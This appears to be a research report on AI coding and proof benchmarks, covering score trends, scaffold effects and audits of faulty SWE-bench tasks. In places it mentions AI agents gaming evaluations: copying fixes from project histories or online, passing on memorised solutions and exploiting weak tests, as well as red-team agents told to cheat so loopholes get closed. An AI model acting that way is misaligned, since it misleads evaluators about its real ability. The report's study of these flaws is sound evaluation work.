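| 2025 | o4-mini | 64 rounds of repair | 22.2% proved |
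| 2025 | Aristotle, from the company Harmonic | not given | 160 of 189 proved, 23 refuted |
| March 2026 | Several general-purpose models | 128 attempts | 10.6% to 19.6% proved |
| March 2026 | Goedel-Code-Prover, trained to split proofs into lemmas | 32 attempts | 68.8% proved |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex with a simple repair loop | about 5 model calls on average | 117 of 187 solved |
| 2026 | Aleph, from Logical Intelligence | not given | 100% reported |
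| October 2026 | EasyProver, running Fable 5 | 1 run | all 189 proved or refuted |

Ganguly and colleagues report the best one-attempt result in the original study as 4.9%, slightly above the 3.6% in the table. Either way, the benchmark went from almost entirely unsolved to saturated in about a year and a half.

The rows do not all measure the same thing. A refutation proves that a theorem is false, which means the benchmark's code does not meet its specification. Harmonic's system refuted 23 theorems, or 12% of the benchmark. Ganguly and colleagues count proofs and refutations together as "resolved" and do not say how many of each they found on VERINA. In Tan's version, the model also had to supply the program, which adds work but lets the model choose a program that is easy to verify.

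The general-purpose models of March 2026 scored lower with 128 attempts than o4-mini did with 64 rounds of repair. This suggests that reading Lean's error messages helps more than starting again many times, though the comparison isn't clean because the models differ.

Scores on NTP4VC rose even faster. Its 600 tasks are verification conditions, logical formulas that a verification tool generates from a program and its specification. Proving all of a program's conditions shows that the program meets its specification. In January 2026, general-purpose models proved at most 1.7% of the tasks and specialised provers at most 3.0%, with eight attempts per task. In October, EasyProver resolved 597 of the 600 with one run per task, proving 588 and refuting 9. The increase reflects a newer model, a new scaffold and probably a much larger budget.

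EasyProver also resolved all 77 Lean tasks in AlgoVeri. It had to prove a fixed theorem about a fixed program, whereas the models Zhao and colleagues tested also had to write the algorithm. On CLEVER, EasyProver resolved 113 (79%) of the 143 tasks that its version of Lean could still compile.

### Better models or better scaffolds?

The clearest comparison between models comes from *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026). Li and Wang translated 159 Rust programs into Lean with a tool called Aeneas and wrote a specification for each by hand, so the agents only had to supply proofs. Two Claude models worked in the Claude Code scaffold with at most 100 tool calls per task. Opus 4.5 solved 3.8% of the tasks and the newer Opus 5.5 solved 73.0%. Both had the same scaffold and call limit, so almost all of this difference must come from the models. The gain between two OpenAI models in OpenAI's own scaffold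 was much smaller, from 12.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 18.9% with GPT-6 Sol.

DafnyBench shows the same effect over an earlier period. The best result in June 2024 was 68%, from Claude 3 Opus. Tan reran the benchmark for the vericoding study with the original prompts and scoring, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89%. Together, the models tested solved about 96% of the problems.

Changing the scaffold around a fixed model has had smaller and less reliable effects. In Tan's experiments, GPT-5.3 Codex with a simple repair loop solved 12 of 26 Lean tasks that an earlier baseline had failed. A scaffold that split proofs into smaller goals and reviewed failed attempts raised this to 18, but it also raised the cost per solved task from $1.57 to $7.37. Adding only Lean tools to the simple loop lowered the count to 6. On VERINA, the model solved 109 tasks with the tools and 117 without them.

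A simpler change worked better in AutoSpec. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first solved 17 of the 159 tasks. Li and Wang gave it a general guidance file with templates for proofs about loops, ready-made lemmas and a map of the relevant library. With the file, the model solved 34 more. They reran only the tasks it had failed, so a second try without the file might also have solved some of them, though probably not as many as 34.

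The guidance file was so useful partly because it gave the agents information about Aeneas that they had not learned in training. Opus 5.5 opened only 6% of the files its proofs cited from Lean's mathematical library, so it must have known most of that mathematics from training. It had to look up far more about Aeneas, opening or otherwise encountering 63% of the files it cited from that library. Weaker models wasted much of their budget on this search.

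A third factor is how much reasoning the model does, which can greatly affect its results. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build whole verified repositories. With the same scaffold and time limit, GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 43 at its default reasoning setting and 27 at its highest. Testing only at the default setting would have badly underestimated the model.

The evidence suggests that better models account for most of the progress on small verification tasks. With about five calls per task, GPT-5.3 Codex solved nearly three times as large a share of VERINA as o4-mini proved with 64 rounds of repair. EasyProver's scores don't help separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, because its developers never tested Fable 5 without the scaffold.

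### Machine arithmetic and loops

Because EasyProver left so little unsolved, Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS, a harder test. An agent writes Rust solutions to programming exercises from the website LeetCode. Aeneas translates each solution into Lean, and the researchers check that both versions give the same outputs on the reference tests. A second agent writes theorems about the translated program. The process produced 2,045 programs and 11,533 candidate theorems.

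These programs are much harder to reason about than ones written directly in Lean. In ordinary mathematics i + 1 always exists, but in the translated program the addition can overflow, so it returns either a number or a failure. Reading from an array can also fail. A proof has to show that none of these failures happens, even if they have nothing to do with the answer. Each loop becomes a pair of Lean definitions that carry all the changing variables, and each loop needs its own invariant.

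One program in the collection sorts the numbers at even positions into ascending order and those at odd positions into descending order. Its 67 lines of Rust become 281 lines of Lean when translated. The theorem states only that the program finishes without failing and returns as many numbers as it received, not that the output is in the right order. EasyProver's proof file is still 336 lines long, because the translation has six loops and the proof must track the array lengths through all of them. EasyProver did not manage to prove that a merge sort with eight loops always finishes without failing.

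EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 theorems, or 52.7%, with 30 minutes for each. The rate fell from 66.7% on problems that LeetCode rates as easy to 37.6% on hard ones. It varied even more with the type of theorem, from 84.1% for statements about edge cases to 31.0% for explicit contracts. Some of the remaining theorems might be false, since an agent wrote them and EasyProver neither proved nor refuted them. EasyProver might prove others with more time, so its limit is probably higher than 52.7%.

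AutoSpec avoids part of this difficulty because Li and Wang replaced most of the machine numbers in their programs with ideal integers, fractions or real numbers. This makes the mathematics tractable, but the proofs do not cover rounding errors or, in most cases, overflow. Loops remained hard. In Opus 5.5's successful proofs, the largest tenth of the theorems contained almost half of the proof steps, and most of these large theorems concerned loops, recursion and invariants. Opus 5.5 solved 89% of the shorter programs and 50% of the longer ones.

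### Proofs inside a large codebase

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes 500 theorems from 23 public Lean repositories, including verified compilers and cryptographic systems. These projects define their own languages and data structures, so a model can't rely on the standard mathematics it saw in training. A VeriSoftBench theorem depends on an average of 38 definitions from its own project, including indirect dependencies, compared with about three for a VERINA theorem.

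The models attempted each task in two settings. In the first, the prompt contained the project definitions and lemmas used in the human proof, and in the second, it contained the whole repository, or as much as would fit. With eight candidate proofs per task and up to three repairs of each, Gemini-3 Pro, the best model, solved 41.0% of the tasks in the first setting and 34.8% in the second. It failed on 59% of the tasks even when it had the right lemmas, so finding them is only a small part of the problem. Success fell as the chains of definitions grew longer. In the two largest repositories, Gemini-3 Pro solved 17.6% of the tasks with the selected material and 10.9% with the full-repository prompt.

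Specialised training in mathematics transferred badly. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved only 5.6% of VeriSoftBench, although it had solved most of miniF2F with far more attempts. The general-purpose models tested on VeriSoftBench were older than those behind the best results on VERINA. One of them, Opus 4.5, solved 31.2% of VeriSoftBench with the selected material but only 3.8% of AutoSpec. Newer models would probably score much higher on VeriSoftBench too, given how far Opus 5.5 surpassed Opus 4.5 on AutoSpec.

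Dalek Bench comes from a single project, the verification of a Rust cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses. Tan turned it into 190 tasks, each with a main theorem and up to 179 helper theorems. A system must prove every theorem in a task to solve it. On a sample of 30 tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 3 with a repair loop and 5 when it also had Lean tools. The scaffold that had done best on Tan's smaller tasks solved only 2, because it used much of its budget splitting theorems into unproductive goals.

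### Building the whole thing

*VeriBench*, by Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, gives an AI agent ordinary Python code to translate into Lean. The agent must also decide which theorems would show that the program is correct, and prove them. *VeriBench* scores 452 such tasks by multiplying five factors and taking the fifth root, so one bad stage pulls down the whole score. The factors include whether the file compiles, whether the proofs are complete and how well the agent's theorems cover those in a reference solution. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's Codex scored 0.42, Claude Code 0.36 and the specialised Leanstral-v2 0.23.

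The agents did worst at choosing which theorems to prove. None of the three averaged above 0.11 for coverage of the reference theorems. An agent can prove every theorem it chooses and still leave out most of what matters. Benchmarks that supply the specification cannot detect this failure, and nearly all the high scores reported above come from such benchmarks.

Vero provides specifications for 43 repository-scale projects and requires AI systems to write the code and proofs. The projects contain 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove, with a limit of 90 minutes per project. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting proved 87.3% of the specifications but fully completed only 27 projects (63%), while Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 8.

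Failures cluster within projects, which makes the gap between those two percentages smaller than it would be if failures were scattered at random. A project has 63 specifications on average, and a system that proved each one independently with probability 0.873 would finish a project of that size about once in 5,000 tries. In the Vero experiments, Ye and colleagues found that the remaining specifications in a project often depended on the same few missing invariants, so one missing invariant could block many proofs. Nine of the 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left.

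Agents sometimes proved more specifications when they could write the code themselves. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated reference algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to verify the original code. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient, and Vero's score does not account for efficiency.

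## How is software engineering ability tested?

Most software has no formal specification to prove it against, so evaluators run the code and see whether it passes tests. Chen and colleagues did this in 2021 with HumanEval's short Python functions. Working programmers usually start with a complaint about a large program rather than a clear description of one isolated function. They find the code responsible, change it and check that everything else still works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "software engineering ability" and distinguishes it from the "coding ability" needed to write a correct function.

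### What a SWE-bench task contains

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers share and discuss code. Users report bugs there by opening an "issue". A developer who fixes the bug submits a "pull request", a proposed change that can include new tests as well as new code. Each task uses an issue that was resolved this way and the version of the code from before the fix.

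OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how two groups of tests are used to grade an agent's changes to code. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they show whether the agent has solved the reported problem. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass before and after the human fix, so they show whether the agent has broken something that used to work. The agent receives the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests. It solves the task only if every test in both groups passes after its changes, but its solution does not have to resemble the human one.

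### One task from issue to verdict

One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that `kernS`, a function that turns text into a mathematical expression, crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. According to the error message, the function uses the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The issue also includes a few lines of code that reproduce the crash.

A sensible agent would start by running those lines, which also show where in the library `kernS` is defined. From the message, the agent can infer that some inputs make Python use `kern` without first running the line that sets it. The agent has to work out which inputs cause this, change the code so that `kern` is no longer used before it is set, and run the example again.

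The evaluator then runs the hidden tests. The developer who originally fixed the bug had added this line to them:

`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

This line crashes on the old code, so the test fails. A careless agent might catch the error and return nothing, which would stop the crash but still fail the test, because the test compares the result with the correct expression. A fix that repaired this case but broke others could fail the older tests. The task is scored only as solved or unsolved, and nobody judges whether the new code is readable.

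OpenAI's reviewers considered this task fair because the issue is clear and the test accepts any correct solution. Other tasks were not fair. In one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue describes a function that ignores its `copy` setting. The hidden test requires the function to give a warning with the exact wording that the developers settled on while discussing the pull request. The agent cannot see that discussion, so it has almost no chance of passing.

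### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers, who screened 1,699 of the original tasks. Three people rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious flaw. This excluded 68.3% of the tasks, probably including some sound ones. From the rest, OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and filled the remaining places at random. The result was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks released in August 2024.

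With its best scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Verified has a smaller share of long tasks, which explains part of the difference. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible tasks.

Most of the tasks are small repairs. Reviewers estimated that an experienced developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45. An agent could therefore score 91% without solving any of those 45.

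When SWE-bench appeared, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the original tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a best score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores at that point, citing faulty tests and memorised solutions. Two months later Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, declared Verified saturated at 93.9% in a comment on Hacker News' *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Another commenter attributed that score to Anthropic's Mythos model. By June, Anthropic's Fable 5 had a reported score of 95.0%, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026).

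Deng and Da (2025) had already introduced a harder successor, *SWE-Bench Pro*, with 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained projects, including business applications and developer tools. The tasks often require changes to several files and might take a professional hours or days. People checked every task and added context where the original description left too much out. To limit contamination, the designers published only some of the tasks and kept two other sets private, one of them drawn from commercial code.

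OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* attributes the 80.3% score to Fable 5 and reports 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose faster than scores on SWE-bench Verified had, although Pro's tasks are harder. Models may really have been improving faster by then. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes training models by reinforcement learning in environments built like SWE-bench, so developers may have become especially good at preparing models for tasks in this form.

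### Work in a terminal

Terminal-Bench covers more than repairs to existing Python projects. An agent works at a command line to achieve a goal such as configuring a network, analysing data or closing a security hole. According to Terminal-Bench, each task comes with a self-contained software environment, a human-verified solution and tests. Version 3.0 widened the range further. Terminal-Bench lists musical scores, engineering drawings and Lean proofs among the files that agents have to produce, so a score on this version no longer measures software engineering alone.

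Tasks like these are difficult to build because an unfair task looks the same as a hard one when every agent fails. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) describes how tasks are checked. The reference solution must get full marks, and an agent that does nothing must get zero. Strong agents then attempt the task, and reviewers read the records to see why they fail. The designers also tell other agents to cheat, so that they can close any loopholes those agents find.

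Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, still found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents, so the ranking was much more trustworthy than the scores.

The table shows Fable 5's scores on three versions of the benchmark, using results from Terminal-Bench's own pages, Snorkel AI and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

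| Version | Released | Tasks | Fable 5 | Best score listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 83.1% | 87.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 33.8% | 42.7%, Claude Opus 5 |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 44.5% | 64.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

Fable 5 scored almost 11 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than on version 3.0, although the model had not improved. For the new version, the designers raised the time limit to eight hours for every task, adjusted the memory and processing power, repaired about 20 tasks and removed eight. They removed two of the eight because all the latest models solved them every time, and two others because solutions had become public. They plan to keep revising the benchmark this way, which should keep it useful for comparing current models. But anyone tracking progress over several years would have to rerun the old models on each new version.

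The best models have similar scores on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, which covers models released up to the end of September 2026. Opus 5.5 leads with 64.8%, followed by the smaller Sonnet 5.5 with 61.8%, each with a margin of error of about three points. Costs differ much more. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2%, but the full run cost about $3,300 with Astra and $600 with Sol.

### Rebuilding a whole program

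Epoch AI developed MirrorCode with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. MirrorCode requires an agent to design a complete program, whereas an agent repairing a program can keep the existing design. The agent gets a working command-line program, its documentation and some example tests, but not the source code. It can run the program on any input and study the output, and must then write a new program that behaves identically.

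Each of the 25 target programs has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new program must reproduce the original's output exactly on all of them. The agent never sees about a third of the tests, so it can't pass by storing a table of known answers. It has no internet access, and the evaluators grade its code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program.

One target is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, but they count as failures under the benchmark's strict rule.

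Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the MirrorCode benchmark in June, with Opus 4.7 leading at 56%. The current leaderboard uses only the 15 larger programs and allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those in the original paper, which covered all 25 programs under different limits.

A reader commenting under the announcement objects that the target programs are mostly collections of standalone functions with little overall architecture, and that access to the original program makes the task ideal for a language model. The point about access seems right, since most developers can't check what a program should do by running a finished copy of it. Success on MirrorCode is good evidence that an agent can complete a long project when the requirements are exact, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when they are vague or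 changing.

Memorisation is another concern, because most of the programs are open source and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI does not rule out some effect. ProgramBench, which the SWE-bench team released in May 2026, has a similar design and covers 200 programs.

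### Speed, competition and fresh tasks

The SWE-bench team has also built two benchmarks without a fixed top score, so they can't saturate at 100%. In AlgoTune, an agent tries to make code run faster while keeping its results correct, and the score is the speed-up instead of a pass rate. In CodeClash, agents write programs that compete with each other. SWE-bench describes it as a test of models as "goal (not task) oriented developers", since the agent has to decide which changes would help it win. Scores on both benchmarks are relative, because a speed-up depends on how slow the original code was and a win rate depends on the opponents.

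SWE-rebench keeps the SWE-bench format but regularly replaces the tasks. Nebius' *SWE-rebench* describes an automated system that collects recent issues and their fixes from public projects. The leaderboard marks results as possibly contaminated if they include tasks older than the model. By June 2026, the collection had 860 tasks, with new ones added every month (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*).

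Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on SWE-rebench's 57 tasks from February 2026, with a score of 65.3%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified that month was 80.9%. Contamination of SWE-bench Verified could explain the gap, but so could harder tasks on SWE-rebench, and the two scores may come from different models and scaffolds.

Using new tasks each month also makes scores less stable. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, scored 43.8% on the January tasks and 57.4% on the February ones. The related model Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% to 58.5%, overtaking Kimi K2 Thinking. Between the two rounds, the organisers removed a limit of 80 steps per attempt and started telling agents the names of functions that some hidden tests call. It is unclear from these scores how much of the rise came from the new rules and how much from easier tasks.

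### One model, several scores

The same model can get quite different scores on the same tasks. The results below come from SWE-rebench, Terminal-Bench and R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026).

| Model and benchmark | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-rebench, February 2026 | SWE-rebench's standard loop | 65.3% |
| | Junie | 62.8% |
| | Claude Code | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | OpenAI's reported result | 88.0% |
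| | Codex CLI | 83.4% |
| | mini-SWE-agent, run by Anthropic | about 81% |
| | Terminus 2 | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Code | 83.1% |
| | Terminus 2 | 80.4% |

In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 solved about four fewer of the 57 tasks than in the standard loop, at more than four times the cost. SWE-rebench suggests this is partly because Claude Code is designed for interactive use, so it sometimes asks a question or waits for confirmation. In an automated run nobody answers, and the attempt can end without any change to the code. But given five attempts per task, Opus 4.6 solved almost as many tasks at least once in Claude Code (39) as in the standard loop (40). The scaffold seems to have affected how reliably Opus 4.6 solved problems more than which problems it could solve.

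The choice of scaffold can also change which model ranks first. When each model runs in its own company's tool, GPT-5.5 scores a fraction of a point higher than Fable 5. With Terminus 2, a scaffold from the Terminal-Bench team, Fable 5 leads by about two points. The margins of error are also about two points, so neither ranking is strong evidence that one model is better.

Scaffolds used to make a much bigger difference. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3%, depending on the scaffold. By July 2025, mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of only 100 lines of Python, reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that newer models need less help. One SWE-bench leaderboard now uses this scaffold for every model. This makes comparisons between models fairer, though someone choosing a product would learn more from a test of that product. Developers'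 own figures still tend to be higher than standardised ones, and Digital Applied found a gap of 17.3 points between the two for one vendor on SWE-bench Pro.

Limits on steps, tokens or spending matter most when agents reach them. When SWE-rebench doubled the step limit for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting from 80 to 160, the score rose only from 36.3% to 38.3%. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, each attempt can use 2 million newly processed tokens and 20 million stored ones, and models almost never reach these limits unless they get stuck in a loop. Long projects are more likely to reach such limits. According to Epoch AI, many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, whereas a single attempt at one of the largest MirrorCode programs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

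The number of attempts can change the ranking as well. In the February round of SWE-rebench, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 42 tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 40 for Opus 4.6. But it solved only 24 tasks on all five attempts, while Opus 4.6 solved 34, and its average success rate on a single attempt was also lower, at 60.9%. A developer who wants correct code the first time should prefer Opus 4.6. SWE-rebench also warns that a company can exaggerate a model's ability by running the benchmark several times and reporting only the best result.

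Internet access creates a different problem, because the fixes for SWE-bench tasks are public and an agent could look them up. Epoch AI therefore blocks internet access and deletes the later history from each copy of a project, since that history contains the human fix. Terminal-Bench 3.0 allows internet access so that agents can use all their normal tools, but agents are told not to search for solutions. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* set out rules for version 2.0 under which an attempt scores zero if the agent found the answer online. To enforce these rules, the organisers require a full record of every successful attempt, because the finished work alone doesn't show whether the agent copied the solution.

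## How far can a coding score be trusted?

In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and found faults in many tasks. Some faults lower scores by making correct solutions fail, while others raise them by letting wrong or memorised solutions pass. A score mixes the two effects, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct it.

### Correct solutions that fail

Some hidden tests require a detail that is missing from the task description, like the exact warning in the scikit-learn task. Such tests remain even in SWE-bench Verified. One task there is to make the diagrams produced by pylint, a tool for checking Python code, show the types that programmers have declared. The developer who made the original change wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name. An agent that writes the same function under a different name fails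 before the tests check any diagrams.

Other prompts omit a whole requirement. One task from SymPy concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations such as xⁿ = a modulo p. The original developer fixed three bugs in this function at once. The task describes only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the bug they were told about and then failed because of the other two.

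A prompt can also be misleading. In a SWE-bench Pro task from OpenLibrary, the agent has to write out entries in a table of contents. The examples in the prompt have one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the prompt exactly will fail. Sometimes the tests are wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, in which the operator "is not one of" should return true for the number 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4]. The test requires false. The project's developers later corrected this mistake, but the benchmark uses the earlier tests.

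Even with a fair prompt and fair tests, the grading software can fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes another flipt task, in which every correct solution edits a certain settings file. The old grading program could not install the hidden tests if the agent had changed a file that the tests also changed. Two models lost 44 runs to clashes of this kind.

### Wrong solutions that pass

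Tests that are too weak raise scores. One flipt task asks for a cache, which stores data for later use, but its tests check only how it handles errors. Dan and colleagues point out that an agent could pass with a cache that never stores or returns anything.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. The models invented plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The stricter tests rejected about one in five of the previously passing solutions from the 30 leading agents (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

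Not all of these rejected solutions were clearly wrong. In the main example in *SWE-ABS*, the agent changes how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The original developer converted the password to text first. Twenty-five solutions skipped this step and passed, because the original tests tried only passwords that were already text. The new test tries non-text passwords and rejects those solutions. The solutions may be careless, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention non-text passwords. The stricter test could have the same fault as the pylint task.

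In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem. One language model looks for requirements that a particular solution may have missed and writes tests for them. The original fix must pass these tests, and a second model rejects any test that goes beyond the prompt. Across five benchmarks, 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4%) failed at least one of the new tests. In one case, an agent had written code for assigning values to an array in reverse order. The code works when the values come from a separate array, which is the only case the official tests cover. But when the array is assigned to itself in reverse, the code overwrites values before reading them, so [1, 2, 3] becomes [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1]. The 34.4% is still a rough figure, because language models decided what each prompt required.

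A prompt can also reveal too much of the solution. One SWE-bench Pro prompt identified the block of error-handling code to change, when it only needed to specify which error should appear. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review of the original SWE-bench in which the issue text or comments contained the answer for 32.67% of successful solutions.

Contamination raises scores too, and it can hide unfair tests. In one Django task, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the prompt does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. A model that had not learned this in training would probably have failed, even if it were better at programming.

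### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

For its February audit, OpenAI selected 138 of the 500 tasks. Its o3 model had failed to solve any of the 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests enforced unstated details of the code. In 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the prompt did not mention, and another 5.1% had other problems.

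The 59.4% covers only the audited tasks and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole SWE-bench Verified benchmark. One Hacker News reader took the result to mean that a quarter of the benchmark was broken, until others corrected this to one in six.

OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks in this way, and they may also contain flaws, though probably of a different kind. Because the audit sampled tasks that models often failed, it was good at finding unfair tests, which make models fail and so lower scores. It would miss most weak tests, which make tasks easier to pass and so raise scores.

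OpenAI also tested whether models remembered the tasks. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some prompts or original fixes. Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code exactly. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

OpenAI concluded from this that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. The evidence for memorisation is convincing, but it doesn't show how much memorisation raised scores, because a model that can recite a fix might have been able to work it out anyway.

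### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI used a different method for SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then covered these tasks:

- AI agents built on OpenAI's Codex inspected each project's code, ran tests and studied why models had failed. They repeated this several times for each task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
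- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these results. In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In July it withdrew that recommendation and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically for testing models.

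The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests. The engineers considered them the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks in which weak tests were especially common. One task requires that users of the forum software NodeBB be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both relevant tests still supply an email address.

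### What a score of 80.3% contains

The best SWE-bench Pro score that OpenAI cites is 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks (about 219) are broken, 512 are sound. At most 512 of the 587 passes can then come from sound tasks, so at least 75 must come from broken ones. The true number is probably higher. If the system solved 95% of the sound tasks, for example, it passed about 101 of the broken ones.

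Weak tests can explain only some of these passes. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and 531 sound ones, so even if the system passed every sound task, at least 56 of its passes were on broken ones. Weak tests were the main fault in about 30 of the 200. Even if the system passed all 30, at least 26 of its passes came from tasks with other faults, most of which should make a correct solution fail. The same calculation with the engineers' figures gives at least 36 such passes.

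The score doesn't show why a model passed such a task. The model might have guessed a function's name from how the project names similar functions, which is a useful skill. It might have remembered the original fix or found a copy of it during the test, a form of cheating that a later section covers. Or the reviewers may have called the task broken when it was only difficult.

The same problem arises with SWE-bench Verified. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no system could score above 83.6%. But Anthropic has reported 93.9%, which requires passing at least 51 of them. So a model can pass the tests for these supposedly impossible tasks, which one commenter on Hacker News took to mean that the tasks can be solved after all. But a model that remembers the original fix can pass without being able to work it out.

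Broken tasks also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two systems both solve all 512 sound tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but one also passes 75 broken tasks and the other passes none. They will score 80.3% and 70.0%, although they did equally well on the sound tasks.

Rankings have changed when benchmarks were corrected or replaced. With the stricter tests that Yu and colleagues wrote for SWE-bench Verified, the leading agent lost 16.6 points and fell to fifth place, while the runner-up lost 12.0 and moved into first. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a similar change in an index of coding agents by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the company replaced SWE-bench Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. GPT-5.5's index score rose from 65 to 76,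 which put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 73. Repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, hardly affected the order, and nobody can know whether a ranking will hold without checking it.

Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that outsiders could not correct every model's score by recalculating it on the sound tasks alone, because OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks.

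### Repairing the tasks

Dan and colleagues, who include one of SWE-bench Pro's original designers, have since published a repaired version of the benchmark. They hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours checking faults that automated audits had flagged. If a prompt omitted a requirement, they added it. A second engineer who had not seen the original task or fix then had to solve the task using only the revised prompt. If the hidden tests were at fault, the researchers usually dropped the task rather than weaken the tests to fit the prompt.

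They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. The table counts each of the 480 affected tasks once, by its main fault.

| Fault | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the prompt omits | 119 | 22 | Lowers |
| Prompt contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers |
| Grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | Lowers |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 | Raises |
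| Prompt gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Raises |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

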